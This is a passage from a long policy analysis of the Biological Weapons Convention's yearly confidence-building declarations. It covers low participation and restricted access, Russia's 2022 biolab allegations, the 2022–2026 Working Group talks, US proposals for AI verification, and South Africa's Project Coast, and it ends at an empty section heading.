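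The convention's Implementation Support Unit asked officials about preparing returns at a workshop in Geneva in late 2024, and about 60 of the roughly 90 participants responded. Of these, 42 per cent had been preparing returns for only one or two years, and a third spent more than two weeks on each one. Just under half said they needed guidance or significant help. In small governments, the same few people may also write the reports due under Security Council resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and the self-assessment of readiness for disease outbreaks that the World Health Organization requests each year.

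Bhutan's delegate said in 2025 that the main obstacle to filing was a lack of resources, not of political will, and other delegations agreed. This is plausible for a small state with no high-containment laboratory, whose return would be short and harmless. It is harder to test for other states, because those that never file have told the ISU very little about why, and a government with something to hide could also plead a shortage of staff. The recent success of training suggests that lack of capacity was the reason in many cases, since help with paperwork would not persuade a state that wanted to stay silent.

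### What the returns leave out

The number of returns a state files doesn't show whether they are honest. Russia has one of the best filing records, though its history with the forms is the most damaging of any state's. Its delegate told the August 2025 meeting that Russia had taken part every year since 1987 and volunteered more than the rules required. Soviet officials had also said that their first returns went beyond the requirements, but those returns described weapons institutes as defensive laboratories.

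Many of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed worried about missing or inaccurate information. Several thought that states share only what they choose to, and that a government is unlikely to report anything incriminating or anything others could not find elsewhere. Some suspected particular states of deliberate omission, though the study does not name those states.

They also described innocent causes. Governments differ over what counts as biological defence, and key terms change meaning in translation. A small office may not know about every relevant laboratory or have anyone to check its draft. The ISU has noticed that states answer the cover sheet's questions in different ways. Governments can ask each other about such things under Article V, but only a few delegations told the researchers that they had ever raised questions with another state.

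The forms have barely changed since 1991. Interviewees pointed out that scientists can do much high-risk research outside maximum-containment laboratories, and that universities and companies now have capabilities once limited to large state programmes. Floor area and staff numbers are also less informative than they were, because modern methods need smaller quantities of germs. Outbreak reports and scientific papers that were hard to obtain in 1987 now appear online long before a yearly return could include them.

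Longer forms would not necessarily be better. A country with a large research sector might be unable to list every laboratory below the highest level, and a poor country might stop filing. According to CBW Events, simpler forms would be easier to complete, but the information might be less useful. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that states were still negotiating in August 2026 over how to handle proposals for changes.

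### Closed to the public

Each government decides whether the public may read its return. Only other states parties can open a restricted return, using a password. In 2010 only 15 states published theirs, up from 11 the year before. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 returns for 2023, of which the public could read 31. In August 2025 the ISU reported that 65 per cent of that year's returns were restricted.

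States that file two versions of their return leave out of the public one some information that they share with other governments. Restricting access may protect sensitive information in some cases, but interviewees doubted that it usually does, since many governments that restrict their returns reveal similar or more sensitive information in their reports on resolution 1540 and on public health. Several thought that some states had chosen restricted access long ago and never reconsidered it, or did not know that their returns were closed. Some delegations suggested letting a state withhold particular passages and publish the rest.

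Closing returns to the public matters because outsiders are the most likely to read them all. University researchers and campaign groups want to compare many countries over many years, which few foreign ministries have time to do. But they can read only about a third of the returns, and they cannot tell whether the rest are more or less candid.

### Who reads them

The ISU's yearly report gives participation statistics but doesn't describe what the returns contain. In 2025 Switzerland's delegate called it "purely of a statistical nature" and asked for a report that would show trends. Without one, each government has to read the returns itself.

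At the 2024 workshop the ISU asked the national officials how often they looked at other states' returns. Of the roughly 60 who answered, 29 per cent said never, 30 per cent hardly ever, 34 per cent sometimes and 7 per cent (about four people) regularly.

Feakes cautioned that the group was not strictly representative, and the bias could run in either direction. Officials who travel to Geneva for a workshop on the treaty probably take more interest in the returns than colleagues who stay at home. But they are also the people who prepare returns, and the most serious readers may work elsewhere, in defence ministries or intelligence agencies. Interviewees told Shearer and colleagues that governments that read the returns tend to choose those from neighbours, countries with similar programmes and states they already suspect. They also said that even rich governments can't give the returns enough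 attention to make full use of them.

Language used to be a large part of the problem. States may file in any of the six official UN languages, and the ISU does not translate the returns. One interviewee recalled an estimate of about a million dollars a year for human translation, nearly half of the treaty's annual budget. The ISU's platform, launched in March 2024, offers machine translation and better search, so some of the complaints in the Johns Hopkins interviews, which ended that January, are out of date. Interviewees also warned that an unofficial translation could change how a reader judged a state's compliance. In the workshop poll, taken months after the launch, well over half of the officials still said they never or hardly ever looked at the returns.

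By August 2025 the platform had more than 440 registered users from 126 member states, and a third of the members had none. It had recorded more than 34,000 page views. That would average about 15 views for each of the 2,300 returns in the archive, and some of those views must have come from officials filing their own returns.

Critics described the same problem long before the poll. Shearer and colleagues trace the complaints about low participation, doubtful accuracy, scarce analysis and restricted access to Chevrier's work in 1998 and a 2011 study by Iris Hunger and Shen Dingli. Filippa Lentzos's "Submit and ... forget?" appeared in an online discussion run by the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2011). An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2011) proposed that states periodically review the returns together and involve civil society. The German article *The Covid19 pandemic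 in the nexus of biological weapons control, biosecurity* found in 2020 that states still submitted their information without any collective review. It argued that better use of the forms could have reduced uncertainty about the pandemic and made false accusations harder to sustain.

Interviewees thought that low participation and neglect of the returns reinforced each other, because officials who see no use for the returns have little reason to spend weeks preparing one. Since 2020, however, participation has risen to a record, although no new body was set up to analyse the returns and the forms are nearly the same as in 1991. This suggests that the link is weaker than interviewees thought, and that states can evidently be helped or encouraged to file returns even if few people read them.

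### What a government learns from its own return

States may file returns partly because the work benefits them at home. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the information had helped them understand their own country's laboratories, defence work and laws. Officials learned whom to call at each institute, noticed new regulations and discovered gaps in how their country carried out the treaty. CBW Events adds that the work connects ministries that would not normally discuss biological weapons with each other. Poorer countries can also use the returns to identify governments that might offer help, and donors can use them to find partners.

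These gains depend on a government wanting an accurate picture of its own laboratories, not on anyone abroad opening the file. In 1986, states agreed on a different purpose, which was to reduce suspicion between them. The interviewees generally thought that the forms contributed to that purpose too, despite their faults. Shearer and colleagues are harsher in their own introduction, writing that the measures "have not made a meaningful impact" on confidence in compliance. The interviews can't settle this because they record officials' views of the system, not whether a return ever changed one government's opinion of another state.

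In the workshop poll, 77 per cent of respondents saw value in some kind of collective discussion of the returns. The treaty's annual meeting would be an obvious place for one, but members have not managed to discuss even the statistics there. CBW Events (2025) reported in December that they had not properly considered the ISU's annual report since the 2022 Review Conference, because they could not agree on the rules for the meeting. The BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) recorded that when they met on 15 December 2025, the chair drew their attention to the new report, and they again failed to adopt a programme of work.

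## Accusations and treaty talks, 2022–2026

In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of doing banned biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. States had created the yearly declarations to clear up such doubts before anyone made an accusation, so the dispute tests what the declarations can do. The test is harsh because Russia had just invaded Ukraine and had reasons largely unrelated to biological weapons for pressing the charge.

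### Russia's charge against laboratories in Ukraine

Russia had campaigned about "biolabs" for years before the war and escalated in 2022, according to Lentzos in *Biological weapon allegations*. Russian officials compiled a dossier that eventually passed 300 pages, and took their claims to the UN Security Council three times between March and the end of May, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023). They persuaded few governments. In June Russia asked for a formal consultative meeting under Article V, which obliges the parties to consult one another about problems. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, records that this was only the second such meeting in the treaty's history.

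Russia based its case largely on documents, including a 2005 agreement that allowed the US Defense Department to help Ukraine's health ministry with "cooperative biological research" and with detecting dangerous germs. In a working paper circulated by the United Nations, Russia drew attention to the agreement's rules on storing dangerous pathogens in the laboratories that the Americans assisted. In another paper in the United Nations files, Russia said it had obtained more than 2,000 pages of evidence about research in 46 Ukrainian laboratories "under control of the US administration". Using the wording of Article I, it alleged that the laboratories held pathogens of types and in quantities that no peaceful purpose could justify.

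The agreement shows that Ukrainian laboratories held dangerous germs and that the Pentagon could assist them, but not that they were part of a weapons programme, because a health ministry has to keep germs to diagnose disease. As with the anthrax at Sverdlovsk, the question was how much the laboratories held and what for.

The declarations could not have settled Russia's dispute with the United States and Ukraine over the laboratories' purposes. The forms ask which germs a defence laboratory studies but not how much of each it holds, and they barely cover ordinary health laboratories that a foreign defence ministry has helped to equip. More importantly, a declaration contains only a government's own account of its purposes, so anyone who distrusted the American and Ukrainian governments could take any omission as concealment. Soviet officials had already shown that a declaration can look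 lawful while hiding a weapons programme, because the ones they filed from 1987 presented weapons institutes as defensive.

The consultative meeting closed on 9 September 2022 with a report, BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022), in which members agreed that the consultation had followed the proper procedure but that they had reached "no consensus" on its outcome. Eight states gave Russia limited support, and more than five times as many backed the United States and Ukraine, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*. No other state joined Russia in formally accusing the two countries. In *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022*, Britain's ambassador, Aidan Liddle (2022), promised to follow the process and to guard the treaty against efforts to undermine it.

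The number of supporters is weak evidence about what was in the laboratories, since governments tend to side with their allies. It does show that Russia's documents persuaded few governments. There is no sign that the American and Ukrainian replies changed Russia's position either.

### The first complaint to the Security Council

In October 2022 Russia lodged the first complaint ever made under Article VI. Its draft resolution would have set up a commission of all fifteen Security Council members to investigate the United States and Ukraine. The commission would therefore have included both Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused.

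According to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance*, only Russia and China supported the draft when the Council voted on 2 November. The United States, Britain and France opposed it, and the other ten members abstained. One abstaining delegation said the allegations lacked evidence. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), a briefing published before the vote, explains that a resolution of this kind needs nine votes even when no permanent member vetoes it.

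The three votes against the draft were legally vetoes, but they did not change the result in 2022, because the draft was seven votes short without them. Critics of the treaty had long expected the veto to make Article VI useless. Arms Control Today's *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States* (2022) describes the vote as the end of months in which Russia had used international forums to make its accusations. By then Russia had tried both of the treaty's procedures for suspected violations. Neither had led to a laboratory inspection, and the accusation had been neither upheld nor withdrawn.

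An honest government bringing the same complaint with better evidence would have met the same obstacles. Article V provides no body to judge the answers, and under Article VI the complainant needs nine votes from governments that have seen only what the two sides chose to show them. Returns might help such a government a little by giving it a statement to compare with other evidence, but they couldn't replace an inspection.

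### A new working group

The treaty's members held their ninth Review Conference at the end of 2022, a few weeks after the Council vote. Against most expectations, they agreed to set up a Working Group on strengthening the treaty. The group was to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", on seven subjects. One was confidence-building and transparency, and another was compliance and verification, on which the members had held no formal talks since the draft protocol failed in 2001.

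The group had 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026 and could decide only by consensus. The conference had urged it to finish before the end of 2025, but it missed that date. When its December 2025 session closed, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft final report, according to CBW Events. The share rose to about three quarters in February 2026, counting passages agreed only informally, and to 93.5 per cent on 21 August.

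These percentages make the group look closer to success than it was. Delegates agree to each passage provisionally, and if the report as a whole fails, none of them has to stand by any of it. They had also left the hardest subjects until last. In August they were still divided over which future bodies should need consensus to act, whether the treaty's annual meeting could take decisions, and how far a state may restrict exports of equipment with both peaceful and hostile uses.

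Richard Guthrie of CBW Events wrote that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft and that the objections in recent sessions had come from Iran and Russia. But his daily reports from August show that the United States also held up several passages, including one on who may pay for international assistance.

### What the draft would change about the forms

On the last afternoon of the August session, delegates provisionally agreed the whole section on CBMs. Its main provisions were already in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated in October 2025. Most of them would help governments with filing. The Implementation Support Unit (ISU) would run regular training, improve the electronic platform and keep up an informal network of experts to assist with the forms. As an interim measure, states that found the forms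 difficult could use the step-by-step method that Japan has promoted. The October draft would also have raised the unit's staff from four to seven, partly to handle these tasks.

The ISU would get no power to check returns. It would compile "factual information" about them in a way that might help governments see trends. This partly addresses Switzerland's complaint that the unit's yearly report contains only statistics, but governments would still have to draw the conclusions themselves.

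Under another provision, states would report, where applicable, on their part in international assistance and cooperation programmes. This might have mattered in the Ukrainian case. If the donor and the recipient both reported, a third government could compare their accounts and ask about any difference, which it cannot do when each state describes only its own laboratories. Russia could still have said that both governments were lying about the purpose of the work, but it would have been harder to present the cooperation itself as a discovery.

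Russia had proposed a new form on military laboratories abroad, and in August it pressed for wording that would oblige members to consider proposals already made. In February, delegates had argued over whether the report should list such proposals at all. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), some opposed listing other states' proposals for voluntary visits, and others replied that the report should list both sets of proposals or neither.

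A form for declaring overseas military laboratories has some merit, since a government can do defence work outside its own borders. But states would first have to agree on which laboratories count. Under the 2005 agreement, a defence department assisted a health ministry, so the two sides in the Ukrainian dispute would very probably have filled in such a form differently. Russia could then have cited the American answer as another false declaration.

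Peru's delegation found the compromise on paragraph 13. Its delegate described a text with one passage referring to a proposal for the CBMs, a second collecting other ideas from that week's discussions, and a third on voluntary transparency exercises. According to a United Nations transcript, the United States and Iran both asked for more time at the morning meeting, chaired by Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil. Delegates accepted the text that afternoon.

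The October draft adopted no new forms and left proposed changes to a review of the whole set, which would start at the next Review Conference in 2027 and then happen once in each five-year cycle. A fixed date for reviewing the forms would be an improvement, although every change would presumably still need consensus.

### Visits by invitation

Some governments have also hosted voluntary visits or peer reviews, in which invited experts from other states see a laboratory or study how the host carries out the treaty. The visitors tour the site, question the staff and discuss what they have learned, and the participants may write a report for other members. The host decides where the visitors go and what they see.

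The October draft encouraged such exercises and left the states that organise them to pay. The ISU would run an online collection of the lessons. As a concession to sceptics, the draft also stated that these activities "are not a substitute for verification" but could provide useful input to talks about it.

Sceptics object that voluntary visits take time and attention that should go to binding rules, and let a government look open without accepting any duty to be so. The objection has some merit. The American scientists who toured a military institute in Leningrad in 1989 saw only what Soviet officials had chosen to show them. A friendly visit to a well-run laboratory provides evidence only about that laboratory on that day.

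Visits are more useful as experiments, like the practice visits of the 1990s that dealt with trade secrets. The October draft asks states to test verification measures with industry in the same way and send the findings to the negotiators. The hosts in the 1990s were honest, so a new exercise would need a host who tries to hide something.

### The argument over legally binding measures

The group's main recommendation on verification, which delegates broadly support, is that the 2027 Review Conference create a new group, open to all members, to work on compliance and verification. Under the October draft, the new group would consider on-site inspections, remote checks, ways to investigate allegations quickly, and "mandatory declarations". The draft states that CBMs can complement verification but should not replace it. Unless members called a special conference earlier, the new group would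 report to the following Review Conference, due in 2032, 31 years after the protocol collapsed. In August Meyer suggested that delegates look for parts of the report that the 2027 conference could put into effect at once.

The disagreement over this new group is about the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which delegates chose in 2022 to avoid prejudging the matter. In February some delegates objected to "possible", arguing that no verification system is effective without legal force. Others replied that a system needs a binding core but can have useful non-binding additions. The United States raised questions about the phrase again in August.

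The yearly forms support the first camp. States have called them politically binding since 1986, yet many members still don't file. A state that was cheating could avoid a voluntary inspection even more easily, by declining it. But a government that accepts only binding measures can also end up with nothing, as happened after 2001. Delegates who want a mixture can point out that the practice visits and training of recent years needed no treaty amendment. The main question is whether small voluntary steps lead to binding ones or become an excuse for not taking them, and there has been little sign since 1986 that they lead to binding ones.

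Delegates also disagreed about what to verify. The United States wanted to limit the work to Articles I and II, the ban on weapons and the duty to destroy them. Some states wanted to include Article X, on peaceful cooperation, so that a country could be found at fault for blocking exports of biological equipment. Others noted that further articles also forbid certain acts. In August the Dutch facilitator, Bastiaan Blaauw, proposed three short passages modelled on Article I, covering prohibited activities; germs and toxins, including their quantities; and equipment and means of delivery. Delegates accepted them and then agreed on almost all of the list of topics, but other wording, including on legal force, remained open. The reference to quantities matters because the existing forms leave them out and Russia's charge against Ukraine depended on them.

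### The American proposal to verify with AI

By September 2025, the United States had opposed new verification measures for more than two decades. On 23 September, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave no details, and the White House and State Department published no plan.

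Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised the treaty's members to stop analysing the details of the proposal and use the unexpected political opening. Jean Pascal Zanders, a researcher who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, was more doubtful. In *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026), he wrote that a serious initiative would have come with a working paper for the December session, and the United States submitted none.

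The United States held a lunchtime event instead, on 15 December 2025. Its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the audience that AI could help governments collect information and fill in their CBM forms. He also mentioned using it to flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He raised verification in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. According to Zanders, the speakers avoided a question from someone at a non-governmental organisation about how AI could be made ready for verification and how anyone would know that it worked.

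By August 2026 the aim had become more modest. The United States and Germany held an event on AI tools for implementing the treaty. UNODA (2026) lists it as covering practical near-term uses and further uses "once AI models are more mature" and the necessary data are available. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory were also scheduled to brief delegates that week on their systems' capabilities and limitations relevant to biological risk.

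Some of the proposed uses of AI are sensible. Software can translate the returns, compare them from year to year and find laboratories that appear in scientific papers but not on a form. SIPRI (2026) sees potential in AI for laboratory oversight and export controls as well as for reporting, partly because laboratories are moving their records from paper to digital systems. It considers AI alongside distributed ledgers, which are shared records that no single party can alter unnoticed.

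These tools depend on the information governments supply. An AI model reading the Soviet return of 1987 would have found a properly completed entry for a defensive institute at Sverdlovsk. The inspectors who used import figures to expose Iraq's programme had powers that nobody has under the BWC. AI could have compared the figures faster, but it could not have obtained them. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly concludes that AI can improve how members gather and compare information but cannot create a verification system they have not agreed to. A government accused on the strength of an AI model's analysis would also want to know how the model reached its conclusion, and a rival could dismiss an American system as easily as it dismisses American intelligence.

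### The last session

The Working Group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the remaining issues. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned the delegates by video that biological weapons "could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers" and that AI could greatly increase the threat, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). The treaty's members were due to begin their annual meeting on 14 December and set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference.

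According to a United Nations transcript, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, had told delegates in August that he was still optimistic. But he feared that if they failed, the whole process could implode and leave them back in 2021, before they had agreed to discuss verification. Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better, and he thought the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be the obvious choice.

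## Did the declarations deter, reassure or mislead?

In June 1991, three months before states agreed on the present forms, Matthew Meselson wrote in the UNIDIR Newsletter (1991) that declarations could reassure governments that might otherwise grow suspicious and discourage a state tempted to cheat. They could also supply a baseline, so that any later departure would prompt questions and perhaps a visit. He expected these benefits from declarations combined with open laboratories, where visitors could enter any part of a declared site and foreign scientists might work alongside the staff. That September the Review Conference expanded the forms but did not open the laboratories.

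Critics of unverified declarations also warn that a false one may leave its readers more confident than they should be. Deterrence, reassurance and misplaced confidence would each leave different evidence. If the declarations deterred cheating, some government would have stopped, shrunk or postponed a weapons programme because of them. If they reassured, some government that doubted an honest state would have dropped its doubts because of that state's declaration. Misplaced confidence is harder to detect, because officials misled by a false declaration feel just as reassured as officials who read a true one. An investigator would have to find officials who became less suspicious after reading a declaration and then show that the declaration was false.

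### What a clean return is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether anyone checks the returns. Suppose one state in twenty is cheating, so that a government with no other information should put the chance for any given state at 5 per cent. In the first case, nobody checks the returns, and 98 per cent of cheats and 99 per cent of honest states file one that looks clean. (Some honest states file a muddled one.) In the second case, readers compare the returns with scientific papers, purchases and satellite photographs, and flag 40 per cent of the cheats and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the honest states. The table applies these rates to 10,000 imaginary states.

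| Invented example | Cheating states | Honest states | Chance that a state in this row is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Clean return, nobody checks | 490 | 9,405 | 4.95% |
| Clean return, readers cross-check | 300 | 9,025 | 3.2% |
| Flagged return, readers cross-check | 200 | 475 | 30% |

An unchecked clean return lowers the estimated probability that a state is cheating from 5 per cent to 4.95. About 95 per cent of clean returns come from honest states, but a reader learns almost nothing from one because cheats submit them almost as often. Cross-checking makes a clean return slightly more informative and a flagged one much more so. Even then, a flag is grounds for questioning a state but far from enough to accuse it, because 475 of the 675 flagged states are honest.

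Readers who already have other evidence gain the most from cross-checking. If intelligence reports had put the chance of cheating at 50 per cent, the same flag would raise it to 89 per cent, while a clean return that nobody had checked would leave it at just under 50 per cent.

The example also gives a rough estimate of how falsely reassured a reader could be. A reader who wrongly believed that inspectors checked the returns and caught 90 per cent of cheats, with the same rate of false alarms, would put the chance of cheating after a clean return at about 0.55 per cent. That is about a ninth of the correct figure.

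Nobody knows the real rates. The Soviet returns show that a cheating state could file a return that looked lawful, and few officials regularly read other states' returns, so for most governments the real system is probably close to the unchecked case. The arithmetic also leaves out deterrence. A state that expected readers to catch 40 per cent of cheats might decide not to cheat, which would lower the 5 per cent cheating rate.

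### Deterrence and South Africa's Project Coast

The Soviet programme is the obvious evidence against deterrence, since it continued for more than four years after the first Soviet declaration. Iraq's case doesn't test deterrence, because Iraq was not yet a party to the treaty when it built its weapons and had no declarations to file. South Africa is a better test because it belonged to the treaty throughout Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological programme that began in 1981 and officially ended in 1995.

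The fullest account of the programme is *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002), a history that UNIDIR published. Chandré Gould had investigated the programme for the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which examined the crimes of apartheid. Two front companies, Delta G Scientific and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, did the work under a military physician, Wouter Basson. Gould and Folb found that the programme made its agents mainly to assassinate the government's opponents and control crowds. They found no evidence that it produced any biological agent on a large scale for weapons. According to the book's preface, however, members of the programme used an organism at least once to try to infect a whole community.

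Project Coast was six years old when countries began exchanging the forms in 1987. The forms had no visible effect on it, and its two companies were running in 1988. In December 1993 South Africa's government stated on Form F, which asks about past programmes, that it had no offensive programme to declare. It listed two defensive programmes, dated 1990 and 1992. In 1995, after the first democratic election, the new government again denied any offensive programme, but said the defensive work had run from 1987 to 1992.

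The 1995 return also named the germs that scientists had supposedly studied to detect them, including the yellow fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis viruses. Roodeplaat had neither the equipment nor the expertise to work with viruses, so either the entry was wrong or another laboratory had done the work, which would have been important news. A reader comparing the two returns could have questioned the changed dates immediately, but questioning the viruses required knowing what Roodeplaat could do, and its scientists did not testify in public until 1998.

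The public learned about the programme by accident. In 1997 the narcotics police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing Ecstasy, and soon afterwards investigators found trunks of project documents at an associate's home. The commission held public hearings on the documents in June 1998. Basson then stood trial on many charges, and a judge acquitted him of all of them in April 2002.

Foreign governments had known something about South Africa's chemical and biological work much earlier. In 1981 an American defence health official, W. S. Augerson, met a South African, probably Basson, at a conference in Texas. The man offered him information about Soviet weapons, and Augerson reported the conversation to military medical intelligence. A South African intelligence general recalled that in about 1985 or 1986 a CIA officer asked him whether Basson was now the main brain behind the country's chemical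 and biological work. The general answered that Basson was involved in countermeasures, a cover story similar to the one Soviet staff had.

In the 1990s the American and British governments protested privately to South Africa, for the third time in January 1995. Among other things, they wanted an honest declaration. Form F was of some use here because it gave the diplomats something specific to ask for. But according to *Biological Weapons Convention* (Rappert and Gould, 2014), one official who took part said the visitors explained what a useful declaration might contain and left the South Africans to decide. The South African government never amended its denial.

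Two programmes that were already running when the forms were introduced cannot show whether the forms deterred anyone from starting a new one. A leader who considered a programme and dropped the idea, partly because someone would have to lie about it every April, would probably leave no record, so the known cases are all failures. Still, there are reasons to doubt that many such leaders existed. A government prepared to break a treaty has little to fear from also breaking a political promise to fill in a form. Detection also deters only if it has consequences, and a permanent member of the Security Council whose return exposed its programme could veto action against it there.

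Meselson's argument for deterrence depended on access, and the cases are consistent with it. South African scientists would have found it harder to maintain the story that their work was defensive if foreign colleagues had worked in the same building, whereas the declaration forms only required someone in Pretoria to write that story down.

### Why other states trusted South Africa

If states based their trust on returns, they should have trusted South Africa less once they learned that its return was false. The evidence was public by 1998, and by 2002 a UN institute had published a 300-page book on it. Brian Rappert, a British sociologist, and Gould reviewed the documents of the treaty's meetings from 2007 to 2012 and found little or no mention of the South African declaration. Nobody remarked on its absence. South Africa meanwhile took a leading part in efforts to strengthen the treaty.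 In December 1998, six months after the hearings, it submitted its *Proposed declaration format for past offensive/defensive programmes* (1998) to the negotiators of the protocol.

Rappert and Gould concluded that something other than the declaration was sustaining confidence in South Africa. Their interviewees thought that between 1 and 10 per cent of delegates knew about the programme, and those who did had reasons to keep quiet. One said his government thought South Africa had reformed enough and was helpful in the protocol talks. Another said that Western states studied the Russian Form F, Eastern states studied the American and British ones, and nobody had an interest in South Africa's. When Germany, Norway and Switzerland began a project to improve the forms before the 2011 Review Conference, the participants left out Form F under what one called a "gentleman's agreement", because they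 feared it would block the other reforms.

Article I permits biological agents only for peaceful purposes, and assassination is not one, whatever the victim's nationality. Some officials nevertheless doubted that a programme for killing the government's own opponents counted as offensive, since it did not target another state. This is a weak defence, but it shows how a government could persuade itself that "no" was a truthful answer.

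South Africa seems to have earned its standing through a change of government, public hearings about the previous government, and the dismantling of its nuclear weapons. In the preface to *Project Coast*, Laurie Nathan and Patricia Lewis credited the country's openness about the programme with giving it authority in disarmament talks. Openness therefore did build trust, but it came through a truth commission and a criminal court, which could compel or coax testimony, while the government still denied everything in its official return.

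Conversely, a distrusted state gains little from an accurate return. One official told Rappert and Gould that Iran could tell "the whole truth" and nobody would believe it. The American and Ukrainian answers to Russia's charges in 2022 were not believed either. Governments seem to judge a return by what they already think of the state that sent it, so the return can do little to change their minds.

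The study has limits. It started with six interviews in August 2013, though Rappert and Gould, in *Verification and Transparency*, put the eventual total at dozens, plus focus groups. The researchers admitted avoiding some awkward questions to stay on good terms with interviewees. They could also see only what delegates had said in public, and governments may have discussed the South African return privately, as the Americans and British certainly did before 2000.

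### Regular contact and knowledge at home

In 2006, Iris Hunger and Nicolas Isla argued that declarations can build trust. They said that states need information about the activities they want to regulate, and that a state's willingness to explain its biological work does most to prevent suspicion. Isla's study of Form F that year compared what countries with past offensive programmes had declared. He found no link between active support for the treaty and candour about the past, and thought that gaps in a state's declarations called its commitment into question. South Africa's experience suggests that other governments did not share this view.

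The yearly declarations can give diplomats a reason to ask each other for explanations, but for the most part they have not done so. Asking can work. In 1988, American questions about Sverdlovsk led Soviet officials to correct an entry. But one of Rappert and Gould's interviewees, who took part in the reform talks, had never heard an open discussion of a particular state's declaration, although American officials do raise questions privately. Officials feared that asking questions would look like a political attack or reveal their own ignorance.

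The evidence for the domestic benefits is stronger, because the delegations that described them to Shearer and colleagues were reporting their own experience rather than guessing how foreigners felt. These benefits also matter indirectly to other states, because a government that has lost track of its dangerous laboratories cannot honestly vouch for them. The effect is probably largest in countries filing for the first time.

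Filling in a declaration helps officials find only the laboratories that nobody has concealed from them. In South Africa, a new government that wanted to know what it had inherited was relying on the officers with the most to hide. In August 1994 General Daniel Knobel, the military's surgeon-general and the manager of Project Coast, gave President Nelson Mandela a briefing whose title called the programme defensive. South Africa's next declaration under the Convention described it the same way.

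The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) reports that the board, which advises the Secretary-General, distinguished two kinds of measure in its discussion of nuclear weapons. Measures that build trust often need years of political effort, while measures that build confidence can work between states that distrust each other. A hotline is useful to enemies, for instance, because each can test whether the other answers. A BWC declaration gives a distrustful reader nothing to test, so it depends on trust in a way that a hotline does not. The board also concluded that transparency alone is no longer enough to hold states to account.

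### Did anyone relax?

The declarations do not seem to have reassured the governments that mattered most. In his February 1991 report to Congress, President Bush welcomed the Soviet data and said in the same sentence that illegal work was continuing. The American and British governments pressed South Africa about its programme despite its denial. In both cases intelligence had made officials suspicious before they saw the declaration, so it had little effect. Less well-informed governments may have been easier to mislead, but only if they read the declarations. Neglect of the declarations has probably limited both the harm done by false ones and the good done by true ones.

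Meselson is the clearest case of a careful outsider whom Soviet officials misled about the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Conversations with Soviet physicians, rather than the Soviet declaration, persuaded him of the Soviet account. This complicates the argument for contact between scientists, because friendly meetings can mislead more effectively than a written declaration when one side controls the evidence.

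In 2001 Donald Mahley warned, on behalf of the United States, that visits under the protocol could give false comfort, but Washington never applied that warning to the yearly declarations. According to a 2011 working paper by Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand, which Rappert and Gould quote, one state publishes reports on other countries' compliance and calls the declarations central to its assessments. The description fits the United States. The American reports note which states have failed to file, and which have filed without declaring past offensive programmes or current work. This is roughly how the cross-checking reader in the invented example uses declarations, learning more from a gap or contradiction than from a declaration with no apparent problems. Many of the people whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed likewise treated declarations as one source among several.

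False comfort may be more common among people who have never seen a return. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), workshop proceedings published in August 2023 by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, states that the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "all include mechanisms for third-party verification". This is true of the chemical and nuclear treaties but not of the BWC. The claim may refer to the Security Council's power to investigate a complaint under Article VI, but the Council has never used that power, and investigating after an accusation is not a system for checking declarations.

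No government lowered its guard because of one sentence in a workshop report. The sentence does not mention the yearly forms, so the mistake may have come from listing three famous treaties together. But specialists in international security helped write it, and they were looking to arms control for models to copy. A reader who took the sentence at face value would be in the same position as the imaginary reader who believes that inspectors catch 90 per cent of cheats.

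Work on the forms could also have given the treaty's members as a group false comfort, by making them feel that they were dealing with verification. Some states told Rappert and Gould that discussing the forms was a way of avoiding that harder subject, and one interviewee who read a draft of their paper asked, "Why, why, why focus on CBMs?" The timing is consistent with this, because members spent much of the period from 2007 to 2013 making the forms easier to complete while verification was off the agenda. But American opposition had kept verification off the agenda since 2001, and would probably have done so without the forms.

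Rappert and Gould also predicted that higher participation might close off more matters from discussion unless delegates became willing to raise awkward subjects. One of their interviewees put participation at about 65 states, and 113 filed declarations in 2024. Verification returned to the agenda in 2022 while participation was rising, which counts against the stronger version of the prediction. But delegates still say almost nothing to each other in public about the content of individual declarations, as Rappert and Gould expected.

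### The missing comparison

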